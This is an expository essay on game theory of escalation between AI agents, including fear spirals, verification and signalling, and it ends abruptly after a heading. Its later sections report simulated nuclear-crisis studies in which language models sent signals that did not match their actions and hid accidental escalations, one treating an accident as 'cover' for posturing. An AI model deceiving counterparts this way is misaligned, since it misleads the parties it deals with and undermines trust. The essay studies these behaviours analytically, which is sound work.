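# Verification, transparency and signalling as remedies for escalation between AI agents

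## When is escalation a reasonable response to a belief?

Two parties can end up in a conflict that neither wanted because each expected the other to strike and preferred to strike first. Verification, transparency and signalling are remedies for this kind of conflict, and each works by changing what one side believes about the other. Verification means checking a claim about an agent's actions, capabilities or policy against evidence that the agent cannot easily fake. Transparency means letting others see how the agent makes decisions, for instance by showing them its code. Signalling means acting in a way that tells others something about one's intentions. Much of the relevant theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists developed it with states and armies in mind, but it applies equally to AI agents, which are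 software systems that act for a person or organisation (their principal) with little supervision.

Suppose two rival retailers each use an AI agent to book delivery vans. Both agents book from the same regional pool, which has enough vans for both retailers as long as each agent books day by day. Either agent can instead block-book vans for the whole season, which costs more and leaves a rival that hasn't done the same with almost no vans. If both block-book at the same moment, they split the pool and each retailer gets its vans at the higher price. Neither retailer has told its agent to harm the other. Each agent must decide tonight, without seeing the other's choice.

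Making agents loyal to their owners does not remove this problem. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that agents at least moderately faithful to their owners will reproduce the mix of cooperation and competition found in human societies, and that delegation may make conflicts arise faster and on a larger scale. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but the reasoning is simple. If the owners' interests clash, the interests of agents that serve them well will clash too.

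An agent's best response is the action that gives it the best outcome, given what it believes the other will do. Sometimes that action is the same whatever the agent believes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on scenarios based on classic games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. The minister's best outcome is to push ahead while the rival keeps to the limits, so believing that the rival is sincere gives the minister no reason for restraint.

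In a stag hunt, by contrast, a player's best choice depends on what it believes its partner will do. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, and to hunt hares if the other hunts hares. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. *GT-HarmBench* classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

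A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defection strictly dominates cooperation. The better strategy may be a random mixture, as Wu, Xu and Yao (2022) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*. Suppose one option always gives a payoff of 1, while two gambles give 3 or 0 in opposite circumstances. Neither gamble alone beats the sure payoff in every circumstance, but choosing between them by coin toss does, because its expected payoff is always 1.5.

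Removing dominated strategies can make other strategies dominated. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers value good, middling and bad cars at $1,000, $500 and nothing but cannot tell them apart. If the three types are equally common, no buyer offers more than their average value of $500. Owners of good cars, who want at least $800, withdraw. The average value then drops to $250, which is below the $400 that owners of middling cars want, so they withdraw too and only the worthless cars are left.

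A rationalizable strategy is a best response to some belief consistent with everyone being rational and knowing it. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* that in finite games these are exactly the strategies that survive repeated elimination of dominated strategies. Only defection survives in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, both strategies survive. I may hunt hares because I expect you to, and you may do so because you expect it of me. Escalation in a stag hunt is reasonable in this sense, but it can still rest on a mistake. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, an essay on bargaining between AI systems, cites the economist David Pearce on this point. When a player has several strategies it could reasonably use, the players' expectations may not match, and each may be playing a best response to a wrong guess.

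### The conflict game

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models conflict between two states as a game that also fits the two booking agents. Both sides choose at the same time whether to escalate or refrain. If both refrain, each gets a payoff of 0. Escalating subtracts c from a side's payoff and adds μ if the other side refrains. A side that refrains while the other escalates loses d. The table gives the payoffs to the agent choosing the row.

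| | Other escalates | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | −c | μ − c |
| **Refrain** | −d | 0 |

Baliga and Sjöström interpret μ as the greed motive and d as the fear motive, and they assume that d is larger than μ. Under that assumption, a retailer with no vans loses more than its rival gains by having them all.

Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to the other side's escalating. If it escalates, it pays c for certain and gains μ with probability 1 − p, so it can expect μ(1 − p) − c. If it refrains, it can expect −dp. Escalating is the better choice when

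μ(1 − p) − c > −dp,

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > (c − μ)/(d − μ).

The right-hand side is the belief threshold. In our standard example, μ = 0.1, d = 15, and each agent's cost c, which only that agent knows, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. An agent with c = 5 has a threshold of 4.9/14.9, or about 33%. If it thinks the other side will escalate with probability 20%, its expected loss is 3 from refraining and 4.92 from escalating, so it refrains. At 50%, the expected losses are 7.5 and 4.95, so it escalates.

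An agent that puts the probability of attack between 33% and 50% thinks peace is more likely but escalates anyway, because an attack would do so much damage if it were unprepared. Agents with a lower c escalate at even lower probabilities of attack. The threshold is 6% at c = 1 and 60% at c = 9.

All of these are coordination types, agents with c between μ and d, which prefer to do whatever the other side does. An agent with c below μ is a dominant hawk. For example, if c = 0.05, then against an agent that refrains, escalating yields 0.05 and refraining yields 0. Against one that escalates, escalating loses 0.05 and refraining loses 15. The formula gives a negative threshold, which no probability can fall below, so no information about its opponent would change this agent's choice. Two dominant hawks facing each other are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dominant hawks make up only 1% of agents in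 the standard example, but remedies that work on beliefs don't affect their choices. A penalty of 0.1 on every block booking would change the payoffs, raising this agent's c to 0.15 and making it a coordination type, whose choice depends on its beliefs. Verification may reveal a dominant hawk to others and help them prepare, but it doesn't change the hawk's choice. Others' fear of meeting a dominant hawk is a separate problem, since it can set off a fear spiral that draws in peaceable agents too.

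A similar divide appears in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which models a game between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better. The humans choose between trusting the AGI and striking first, and the AGI chooses between cooperating and fighting. The stag-hunt version has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, and expectations help determine which occurs. Once the AGI's net incentive to confront is zero or positive, only the violent equilibrium remains. According to the paper, this incentive may grow if the AGI expects an attack. An outsider could then have trouble telling whether the AGI was acting out of fear or greed.

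### The beliefs behind the threshold

A supporting belief is any belief that makes escalation a best response. For the agent with c = 5, such a belief must either raise p above 33% or lower the threshold enough that a smaller p exceeds it. Agents rarely start with a value for p. They usually form it from other beliefs, which require different kinds of evidence.

The most direct kind of belief is one about the other side's action. The booking agent may have noticed van availability falling and concluded that a block booking is under way. Without such a clue, it can rely on a belief about the rival's motives. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival is a dominant hawk, then p is at least 40%.

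Beliefs about capabilities affect both p and the threshold. An agent that thinks its rival cannot make a block booking at all can set p to zero. The threshold changes because capabilities also determine how much an attack would hurt. If the agent with c = 5 wrongly puts its loss at 50 instead of 15, its threshold drops from 33% to about 10%. If it finds a back-up supplier and the loss shrinks to 6, the threshold rises to 83%. A value of p between 33% and 83% then no longer justifies escalation, even though the agent has learned nothing about its rival's intentions.

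The last supporting belief is about what the other side believes about oneself, and it alone can lead to escalation. Suppose both agents have c = 5 and both know it. Neither has anything to gain by attacking a peaceful rival. But if A thinks that B puts a 40% chance on A's escalating, A must expect B to escalate, and A's best response is to escalate too. Baliga and Sjöström quote a case from Thucydides in which envoys from Corcyra, who wanted Athenian help against Corinth, argued that war with Sparta was coming anyway because the Spartans already feared Athens. This claim about Spartan beliefs helped to win the Athenians over.

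The main remedies differ in which of these beliefs they can touch.

| Remedy | What the other side receives | Belief it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | A free, uncheckable statement, such as "I will book day by day" | The sender's next action |
| Costly signal | A step worth its price only to a peaceable agent, such as a non-refundable deposit on daily bookings | Motives |
| Readable code | The program that will make the choice | The action, including how it depends on the reader's own program |
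| Testing | The agent's behaviour in staged situations | Motives and capabilities, and through them the likely action |
| Inspection | Records, accounts or equipment | Capabilities and past actions |

The table has no row for the belief about oneself, because addressing that belief depends on who knows about the evidence. If A secretly inspects B and learns that B is harmless, B is still as afraid of A as before. A knows this, so A still has a reason to expect trouble. Each side has to see evidence about the other, and each has to know that the other has seen it. Readable code comes closest to providing this by itself, since two programs that read each other can each make restraint conditional on the other's restraint, an arrangement known as program equilibrium.

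### Why learning does not settle the matter

Agents that play the same game many times might learn to stop escalating, since they can see which actions have higher payoffs and shift towards them. The standard model of this adjustment is the replicator dynamic, under which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, studied a family of learning rules, including the replicator dynamic, in which each player keeps a running total of the payoff every action would have given and favours the actions with high totals. They proved that strictly dominated strategies die out under all these rules, including strategies that become dominated only after others have been eliminated. A player who follows such a rule abandons its dominated strategies whatever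 the other players do.

That result covers foolish behaviour but not escalation out of fear, because escalation is not a dominated strategy for a coordination type. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also proved that every strict Nash equilibrium, one in which each player has a single best response, is asymptotically stable, which means that play starting close enough to it converges to it. Mutual escalation between two agents with c = 5 is a strict equilibrium, since an agent that switched to refraining would lose 15 instead of 5.

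The conflict game shows how this plays out. Let both agents start with the same probability x of escalating. The advantage of escalating over refraining is then 14.9x − 4.9, and under the replicator dynamic x changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(14.9x − 4.9).

The probability of escalation falls towards zero if it starts below the belief threshold of 33%, for example at 30%, and rises towards one if it starts above it, for example at 40%. Agents that end up escalating won't learn to stop, since every round of mutual escalation confirms that refraining would have been worse. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) extends the result to agents that see only noisy payoffs from the actions they took. A single outcome is stable and attracting under such learning if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. Peace between coordination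 types is also a strict equilibrium, so learning will preserve an existing peace, but it doesn't favour peace over war.

Some learning rules do not even guarantee that an agent will discard dominated strategies. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, no single action played throughout would have earned it more on average than what it did. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, showed that play can meet this standard while using only strictly dominated actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos give an example with four actions, A to D, in which B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D 1/3 less than C. Both players choose B together half the time and D together the other half, earning 2/3 per round. Always playing A would have earned 1 against B and 0 against D, an average of 1/2, and the same goes for C. The players therefore have no regret, although a better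 action was available in every round, because the test compares their earnings only with those from fixed actions, not with those from switching to A whenever they played B.

No-regret learners cannot keep playing a dominated strategy in the conflict game or the prisoner's dilemma. With only two actions, the better one is a fixed action, so an agent that keeps playing the other accumulates regret. In larger games, they can. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed congestion games, where shared resources get worse as more agents use them, in which no-regret algorithms converge at the best possible rate while every agent plays a strictly dominated strategy in every period. They chose the algorithms adversarially, so the result proves that the no-regret guarantee is weak but doesn't predict how ordinary learners behave.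 Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also found a large class of no-regret rules that does eliminate dominated strategies. Speed is the more practical worry. Wu and colleagues proved that standard no-regret algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to eliminate strategies that become dominated only after a long series of others are removed, because old experience keeps influencing new choices. A variant that gives older experience less and less weight needs only polynomially many rounds.

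All of this assumes that agents play the same game repeatedly, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's players meet once. An agent facing a single serious confrontation has to extrapolate from whatever else it knows about the other side. DiGiovanni doubts that this will be enough to determine its beliefs, even if it is a very capable AI system. The other agent made its past choices under beliefs that it has since revised, often with less at stake. An agent also can't simply ask what it would do in the other's place, because there may be several clusters of rational agents, each able to predict accurately only its own members. The argument is general and has no experiments to support it, but it assumes only that two competent agents face a new situation with a limited record of past behaviour.

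## How can a small chance of meeting an aggressor make everyone escalate?

An agent that knows almost nothing about its rival may still know that aggressors are rare. In the standard example, only one agent in a hundred is a dominant hawk, and an agent with c = 5 refrains unless it puts the chance of attack above 33%. Nearly all agents would refrain if dominant hawks were the only danger, but each agent also has to allow for how its rival will react to the same small risk.

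Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a fight as each one's fear compounded the other's. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar just to leave, yet each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that this can happen to rational players when neither knows the other's costs.

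### The fear spiral

Solved for the agent's cost instead of the probability p of an attack, the condition for escalating is

c < μ + p(d − μ).

Lower costs always make escalation more attractive, so each agent's strategy comes down to a cutoff x: escalate if c is below x, and refrain otherwise. Let F(x) be the share of agents with a cost below x. Against a rival that uses the cutoff x, p equals F(x), and the best response is to escalate whenever c is below

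Γ(x) = μ + F(x)(d − μ).

With costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, F(x) is x/10, and Γ(x) = 0.1 + 1.49x.

Dominant hawks escalate whatever they believe, so everyone knows that the cutoff is at least 0.10 and the chance of attack at least 1%. That is enough to make an agent with c = 0.2 escalate, because it would lose 0.15 on average by refraining and only about 0.10 by escalating. The cutoff therefore rises to Γ(0.10), or 0.25. Every agent can work this out and now expects at least a 2.5% chance of attack, so agents with costs up to 0.47 escalate too. The next cutoffs are 0.80, 1.29, 2.03, 3.12, 4.75 and 7.18, followed by one above 10, the highest cost any agent has. Everyone escalates, although 99% of agents would rather have peace and 98% of the pairs that fight contain no hawk.

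Each step eliminates a strategy that has just become strictly dominated, as in Akerlof's car market. Escalation is therefore the only rationalizable strategy for every type. In a stag hunt with known payoffs, both actions survive this elimination, so uncertainty about costs is what removes the peaceful equilibrium here.

Making hawks rarer doesn't help much. If μ falls to 0.001, only one agent in 10,000 is a dominant hawk, but the spiral still reaches everyone, though it takes 22 steps instead of 10. Universal restraint is an equilibrium only when μ is exactly zero.

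The number of steps matters if agents reason imperfectly. An agent with c = 5 escalates only if it follows the argument as far as the ninth cutoff. If it stops at the third, it expects fewer than 5% of agents to escalate, so it refrains. *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024), a study of civilisations that could destroy one another pre-emptively, found that deeper reasoning about other minds makes the problem worse. Some language-model agents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) justified attacking as a precaution, which shows that such agents can take the first step.

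### What stops the spiral

A dominant dove is an agent whose cost of escalating is above d, so it would rather suffer an attack than prepare for one. The standard example has no dominant doves, because the highest cost of escalating is 10 and d is 15. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives the absence of dominant doves as the reason the cascade spreads through the whole population.

Suppose that all the retailers find back-up suppliers, which cuts the loss d from 15 to 9. A tenth of the agents are now dominant doves. The spiral starts as before, but it stops at the point where Γ(x) = x. With costs spread evenly up to a highest cost c̄, and c̄ above d, that point is

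x̂ = μc̄/(c̄ − d + μ).

With d = 9, x̂ is 0.91, so about 9% of agents escalate. Every extra 1% of agents that escalate frightens only another 0.89% into joining them, so each wave is smaller than the last and the spiral dies out. In the standard example, every extra 1% frightens another 1.49%.

Under the formula, the share of agents that escalate equals the number of dominant hawks divided by the total number of dominant hawks and dominant doves.

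| Loss d | Dominant hawks | Dominant doves | Agents that escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 9.9 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 9.5 | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 9 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 50% | 2% |

A few agents that cannot be intimidated thus protect many others, even if nobody can identify them, as long as everyone knows roughly how common they are.

### Why rare aggressors start no spiral in Kydd's model

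The political scientist Andrew Kydd had already modelled mutual suspicion in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In his model, states are either greedy or security-seeking, and each is unsure of the other's motives and of what the other believes about its own. He showed that an arms build-up can rationally increase a rival's fear, which earlier writers had often attributed to psychological bias. But Baliga and Sjöström observe that if greedy states are rare enough to begin with, the security-seeking states in Kydd's model have no reason to arm.

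Suppose that 1% of agents are dominant hawks and the other 99% have c = 5, instead of the evenly spread costs in the standard example. The peaceable agents face a 1% chance of attack, far below their threshold of 33%, so they can safely refrain. There are no agents with costs of 0.2 or 0.5 for the hawks to frighten first. Peace would remain possible until hawks made up about a third of the population.

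Baliga and Sjöström trace the difference to Kydd's use of separate types instead of a continuous range. More exactly, it depends on the gap between the hawks and everyone else. A hundred equally common types with costs of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 9.95 produce a spiral that reaches them all, while a continuous range produces no spiral if agents with low costs are scarce enough. For populations without dominant doves, Baliga and Sjöström's test is whether F(c)d is at least c at every cost c. If so, any positive μ leads to universal escalation. If not, a small enough μ allows an equilibrium in which some agents refrain.

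Costs that cluster around a known value fail this test, so the spiral needs each side to be quite uncertain about what escalation costs the other. How uncertain real AI agents are about each other's costs is an empirical question. Costs might vary widely among booking agents that serve retailers of very different sizes, but they would not among agents that serve near-identical shops.

### When everyone knows there are no hawks

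Suppose an inspection publicly establishes that no agent has a cost below 0.1. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because no agent has a reason to attack a rival it expects to refrain. But mutual escalation is still an equilibrium, because an agent that is certain of an attack loses 15 by refraining and at most 10 by escalating. The inspection removes the belief that started the spiral, but an agent that has any other reason to be certain its rival will escalate will still escalate.

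Baliga and Sjöström expect rational players who know they are in a stag hunt to settle on peace, perhaps after talking. That is plausible, but risk dominance, a standard criterion for choosing between equilibria, often favours escalation. Roughly, it selects the outcome whose actions are safer for players unsure what the other will do. Escalation is risk-dominant for a pair of agents if their costs add up to less than d + μ, or 15.1, and about 88% of hawk-free pairs in the standard example meet that condition.

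Peace can also break down without hawks. If 1% of agents will block-book because of a software fault, the other side faces the same danger as it would from hawks, and the cutoffs rise through the same sequence as before. Schelling developed a formal model of this kind, in which a false alarm can trigger an attack. Proof of good intentions doesn't reduce this danger, because the faulty agents have good intentions too.

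Evidence about just one agent's cost can be enough. The spiral grows by passing back and forth between two agents with hidden costs, and Baliga and Sjöström show that it cannot take hold if one agent's cost is common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that A has c = 5. B could be any type, so A faces a 1% chance of meeting a hawk, and at that risk A still prefers to refrain. B knows this, so it refrains too unless it is a hawk. The same reasoning applies if A's known cost is anything above 0.25, which covers 97.5% of agents. Even then, peace is only one of two equilibria, and the agents need some way of settling on it.

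One way to prevent mutual escalation is for the agents to act in turn. If A books first and B can see that A has booked day by day, B doesn't have to guess what A will do, and it will refrain from escalating if it prefers to match A's choice. A can foresee this, so mutual escalation is no longer an equilibrium as long as A trusts B enough and B can see A's choice clearly.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

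To avoid escalation, agents need to see each other clearly as well as have good motives. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is imperfect observation of its actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has observed or how much it now trusts one's own side.

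Like Kydd's, the model of mistrust has two types of player: normal players, who are coordination types, and bad players, who act as dominant hawks. Both sides move at once. If normal agents have c = 5, a peaceful equilibrium exists only if each side puts the chance that the other is bad at 33% or less. This trust must be mutual. Even if everyone knows that A is normal, both sides escalate if A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is bad.

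In the case of misperception, the players move in turn, and the second player, B, mistakes restraint for attack with probability π. Suppose B will answer an apparent attack with a real one. A loses 5 by escalating. It loses 15 by refraining if B then escalates, whether out of malice or by mistake, and nothing otherwise. A therefore refrains only if the total chance that B escalates is no more than a third. This requires A to put the chance that B is bad below 26% when π is 10%, and below 5% when π is 30%.

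Misunderstandings arise when the players meet repeatedly and take turns going first. Suppose 1% of agents are bad, and normal agents mistake restraint for an attack once in 200 times. If A holds back and B mistakes this for an attack, B's estimate of the chance that A is bad rises from 1% to 67%, because attacks by bad agents are about twice as common as such mistakes. B then escalates. What happens next depends on whether A knows about B's mistake.

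If both sides can see what B observed, A understands B's reaction and keeps refraining until B reads its move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that two normal players will then eventually reach lasting peace. If A cannot see B's mistake, it sees only an attack. A allows that B may have misread its first move, but its suspicion that B is an aggressor still rises to 50%. A then escalates too, so B stays afraid, and the two peaceable agents remain in conflict permanently.

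A shared log of how each agent classified the other's actions would make private misreadings public, but publicity has risks too. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) adds private reassurance to a related model and gives each exchange a small chance of leaking. In that model, leaked records coordinate beliefs, sometimes on lasting peace and sometimes on lasting conflict, and news of a failed reassurance can prolong the fighting.

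Forgetting can also end a conflict. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's last version of the repeated game, players remember only the other side's most recent opening move, like a booking agent restarted each season with only the previous season's log. After enough rounds, a conflict is only weak evidence that the other side is an aggressor, because a misreading could easily have started it. A normal player therefore tries restraint again, and peace holds until the next misreading.

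With the numbers above, these fresh starts come every five rounds, and the agents spend about 1.5% of rounds in conflict. Making misreadings five times rarer only reduces this to 1.1%, because a hostile-looking move is then stronger evidence of a bad opponent, so fresh starts come only every 21 rounds. Kydd predicted from a one-shot model that tragic conflicts between security seekers would be a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improved. In the repeated game with short memories, the time lost to conflict has a floor, however rare misreadings become. The floor is about 1% of rounds if the agents initially put the chance of a bad opponent at 1%, and about 12% if they put it at 10%.

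## Do today's AI agents escalate because of what they believe?

The fear spiral affects only agents that choose the best response to their beliefs. If a booking agent with c = 5 chooses this way, evidence that lowers its estimate of an attack from 50% to 20% will make it refrain. But an agent built on a language model might also escalate because its prompt emphasizes danger, because it picked up a habit of retaliating in training, or because its answers are partly random. Evidence about the rival would not help with any of these. An agent acts on its beliefs if its choices change when its estimate of the rival changes, and stay the same when only the wording of its prompt changes.

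### Forecasts and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The leaders chose among 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, with sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats in between. Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 to 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but showed the models only the descriptions.

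On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action the other had taken.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
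| Average size of forecast error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the rival's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Rival's action minus forecast, on average | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Own actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Own actions at least 50 points above the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |

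GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. Conventional moves look easy to forecast because the scale places them close together. Limited sanctions and an artillery exchange are only 40 points apart, while most neighbouring nuclear actions are at least 100 apart. Models also noticed warning signs without changing their forecasts. In one game, Gemini remarked that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast another threat anyway and lost to a strike on that turn.

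In their private reasoning, the models connect their actions to their beliefs. Claude, for instance, judged GPT-5.2 to be a bluffer that would back down, pressed its advantage, and won all three of their games that had no deadline. But Payne built some of this connection into the design by giving each model its own forecast when it chose an action and requiring it to explain how the two fitted together. An agent that nobody asks for a forecast may connect its actions to its beliefs less closely. Payne also never changed a model's forecast while keeping everything else the same, so the games can't show that the forecasts caused the actions.

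The scoring matters even more for the question of fear, because it rewarded attacks on peaceful rivals. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A model that was sure its rival would show restraint could therefore gain by going one step further, much like a dominant hawk. GPT-5.2 was reliably restrained in the games without deadlines and lost all four that it played against other models. Proof of its peaceful intentions would only have made it a safer target. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how a frightened agent responds to reassurance.

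### Signals, accidents and threats

Payne interprets many of the gaps between signal and action as deliberate deception. When Claude's action scored below 200, it matched the signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went beyond what it had announced, and above 500, 60% did. Some of this pattern comes from sorting the turns by action, because a higher-scoring action leaves more room for a signal below it. Rivals also saw each signal only after the turn was over, so a false one could affect only the sender's reputation and could not mislead them about the move in progress.

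One of Payne's main examples of an exploited reputation is also less clear than it looks, because GPT-5.2 chose what it had signalled on the decisive turn. It had often done less than it signalled before it destroyed Gemini with an all-out nuclear attack. On the turn of that attack, it signalled and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

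These accidents are better evidence that models try to manipulate beliefs. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps and telling only that model. This happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their rivals, but none explained that an escalation had been unintended. Claude reasoned in one game that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

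The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this an attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances, but it may have been a fair inference. By the rates in the table, the models went at least 50 points beyond their signals about 105 times, and accidents can account for at most 46 of these. A rival that assumed every such jump was deliberate would have been right more often than not. This is the misperception problem from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Better reasoning wouldn't have solved it, because the rivals needed a way to check which escalations were accidents.

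Threats seldom led rivals to back down. The models issued 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. The other 73% include rivals that carried on as before, so 73% is not the rate of counter-escalation. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions of any kind. For actual nuclear strikes, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another.

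GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and usually followed through. Rivals came to rate Claude's threats as more credible, but this hardly affected their immediate responses. They de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. That conclusion rests on one game, in which two copies of Claude trusted each other's signals, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other just as much, but played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. The three games also used different scenarios. In the conflict game, credible signals move p towards zero if they show that the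 rival is peaceful and towards one if they show that it is aggressive.

### What deadlines changed

The largest change in any model's behaviour came with a deadline and had little to do with its rival. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action scored 78, and it used nuclear weapons in 17% of games. In games with a deadline, its average action scored 200, it used nuclear weapons every time, and it won six of its eight games.

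A deadline changes the payoffs, because whoever is behind on the last turn cannot recover. It gives no information about the other side's intentions. Escalating in response to a deadline may be rational, but evidence that the rival is peaceful would not remove the reason for it. Payne suggests that training from human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that certain defeat could override, though he acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside the company.

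He also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the rest. The prompt for one scenario supplied a belief that supports escalation by telling each leader that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini acted on this belief and chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4. Claude, facing Gemini, noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and opened by returning its forces to their original positions, one of the few times in the tournament that doubts about the evidence held a model back.

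In about 650 choices, the three models never made any of the eight available concessions, whatever they forecast. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting line. This could be a trained habit or a response to the scoring, since a model lost territory when it conceded.

### Games in which beliefs should and shouldn't matter

Fear and greed are hard to separate within a single game, but comparing different games can help. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 short scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each prefers to go straight if the other swerves but to swerve if the other goes straight. A model advises each side separately, and the benchmark measures how often the two pieces of advice produce the best total outcome.

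| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 55% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
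| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 38% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Average | 47% | 57% | 77% |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff defects in every prisoner's dilemma, and cooperates in a stag hunt if it trusts its partner. Gemini 3 Flash comes close, cooperating in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts. Five of the fifteen models cooperate less often in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas.

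An agent that wanted the best total for both sides could behave this way, even though it looks irrational. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each if both sides cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating then always gives the higher total, 6 rather than 5 if the other side cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if it defects. Now suppose a stag hunt pays 4 each for hunting the stag together, 3 for hunting hares and nothing for hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag gives a total of 8 rather than 3 if the partner does the same, but 3 rather than 6 if the partner hunts hares. Even an unselfish agent therefore needs to trust its partner before hunting the stag. GPT-5.2's 31% might reflect distrust, which evidence about the partner could remedy. But the benchmark scores only choices, not forecasts of what the partner will do, so its results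 cannot confirm this.

Chicken provides more direct evidence. In a further test, *GT-HarmBench* gave six models scenarios with added text describing, for example, an exchange of messages or a binding contract. When the models learned that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, so the models were acting on what they had learned about the other side. The result is also a warning that reassurance, which encourages restraint in a stag hunt, encourages aggression in chicken.

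A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side helped most, raising the share of best total outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. An agent that receives a recommendation learns both what to do and what to expect of the other side, so this gain could come from agents following instructions as much as from what they believe about the other side.

Framing had large effects too. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of best total outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken by 10.6 points on average. With only the payoffs left, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Beliefs about the other side can't explain that shift, because a selfish player defects whatever it expects the other side to do. The stories may have conveyed risks that the numbers left out, such as accidental war. In games where the two sides simply had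 to pick the same option, shuffling the list of options lowered the models' performance by 10.5 points, and missing information about risks can't explain that drop.

### When the answer changes and the evidence doesn't

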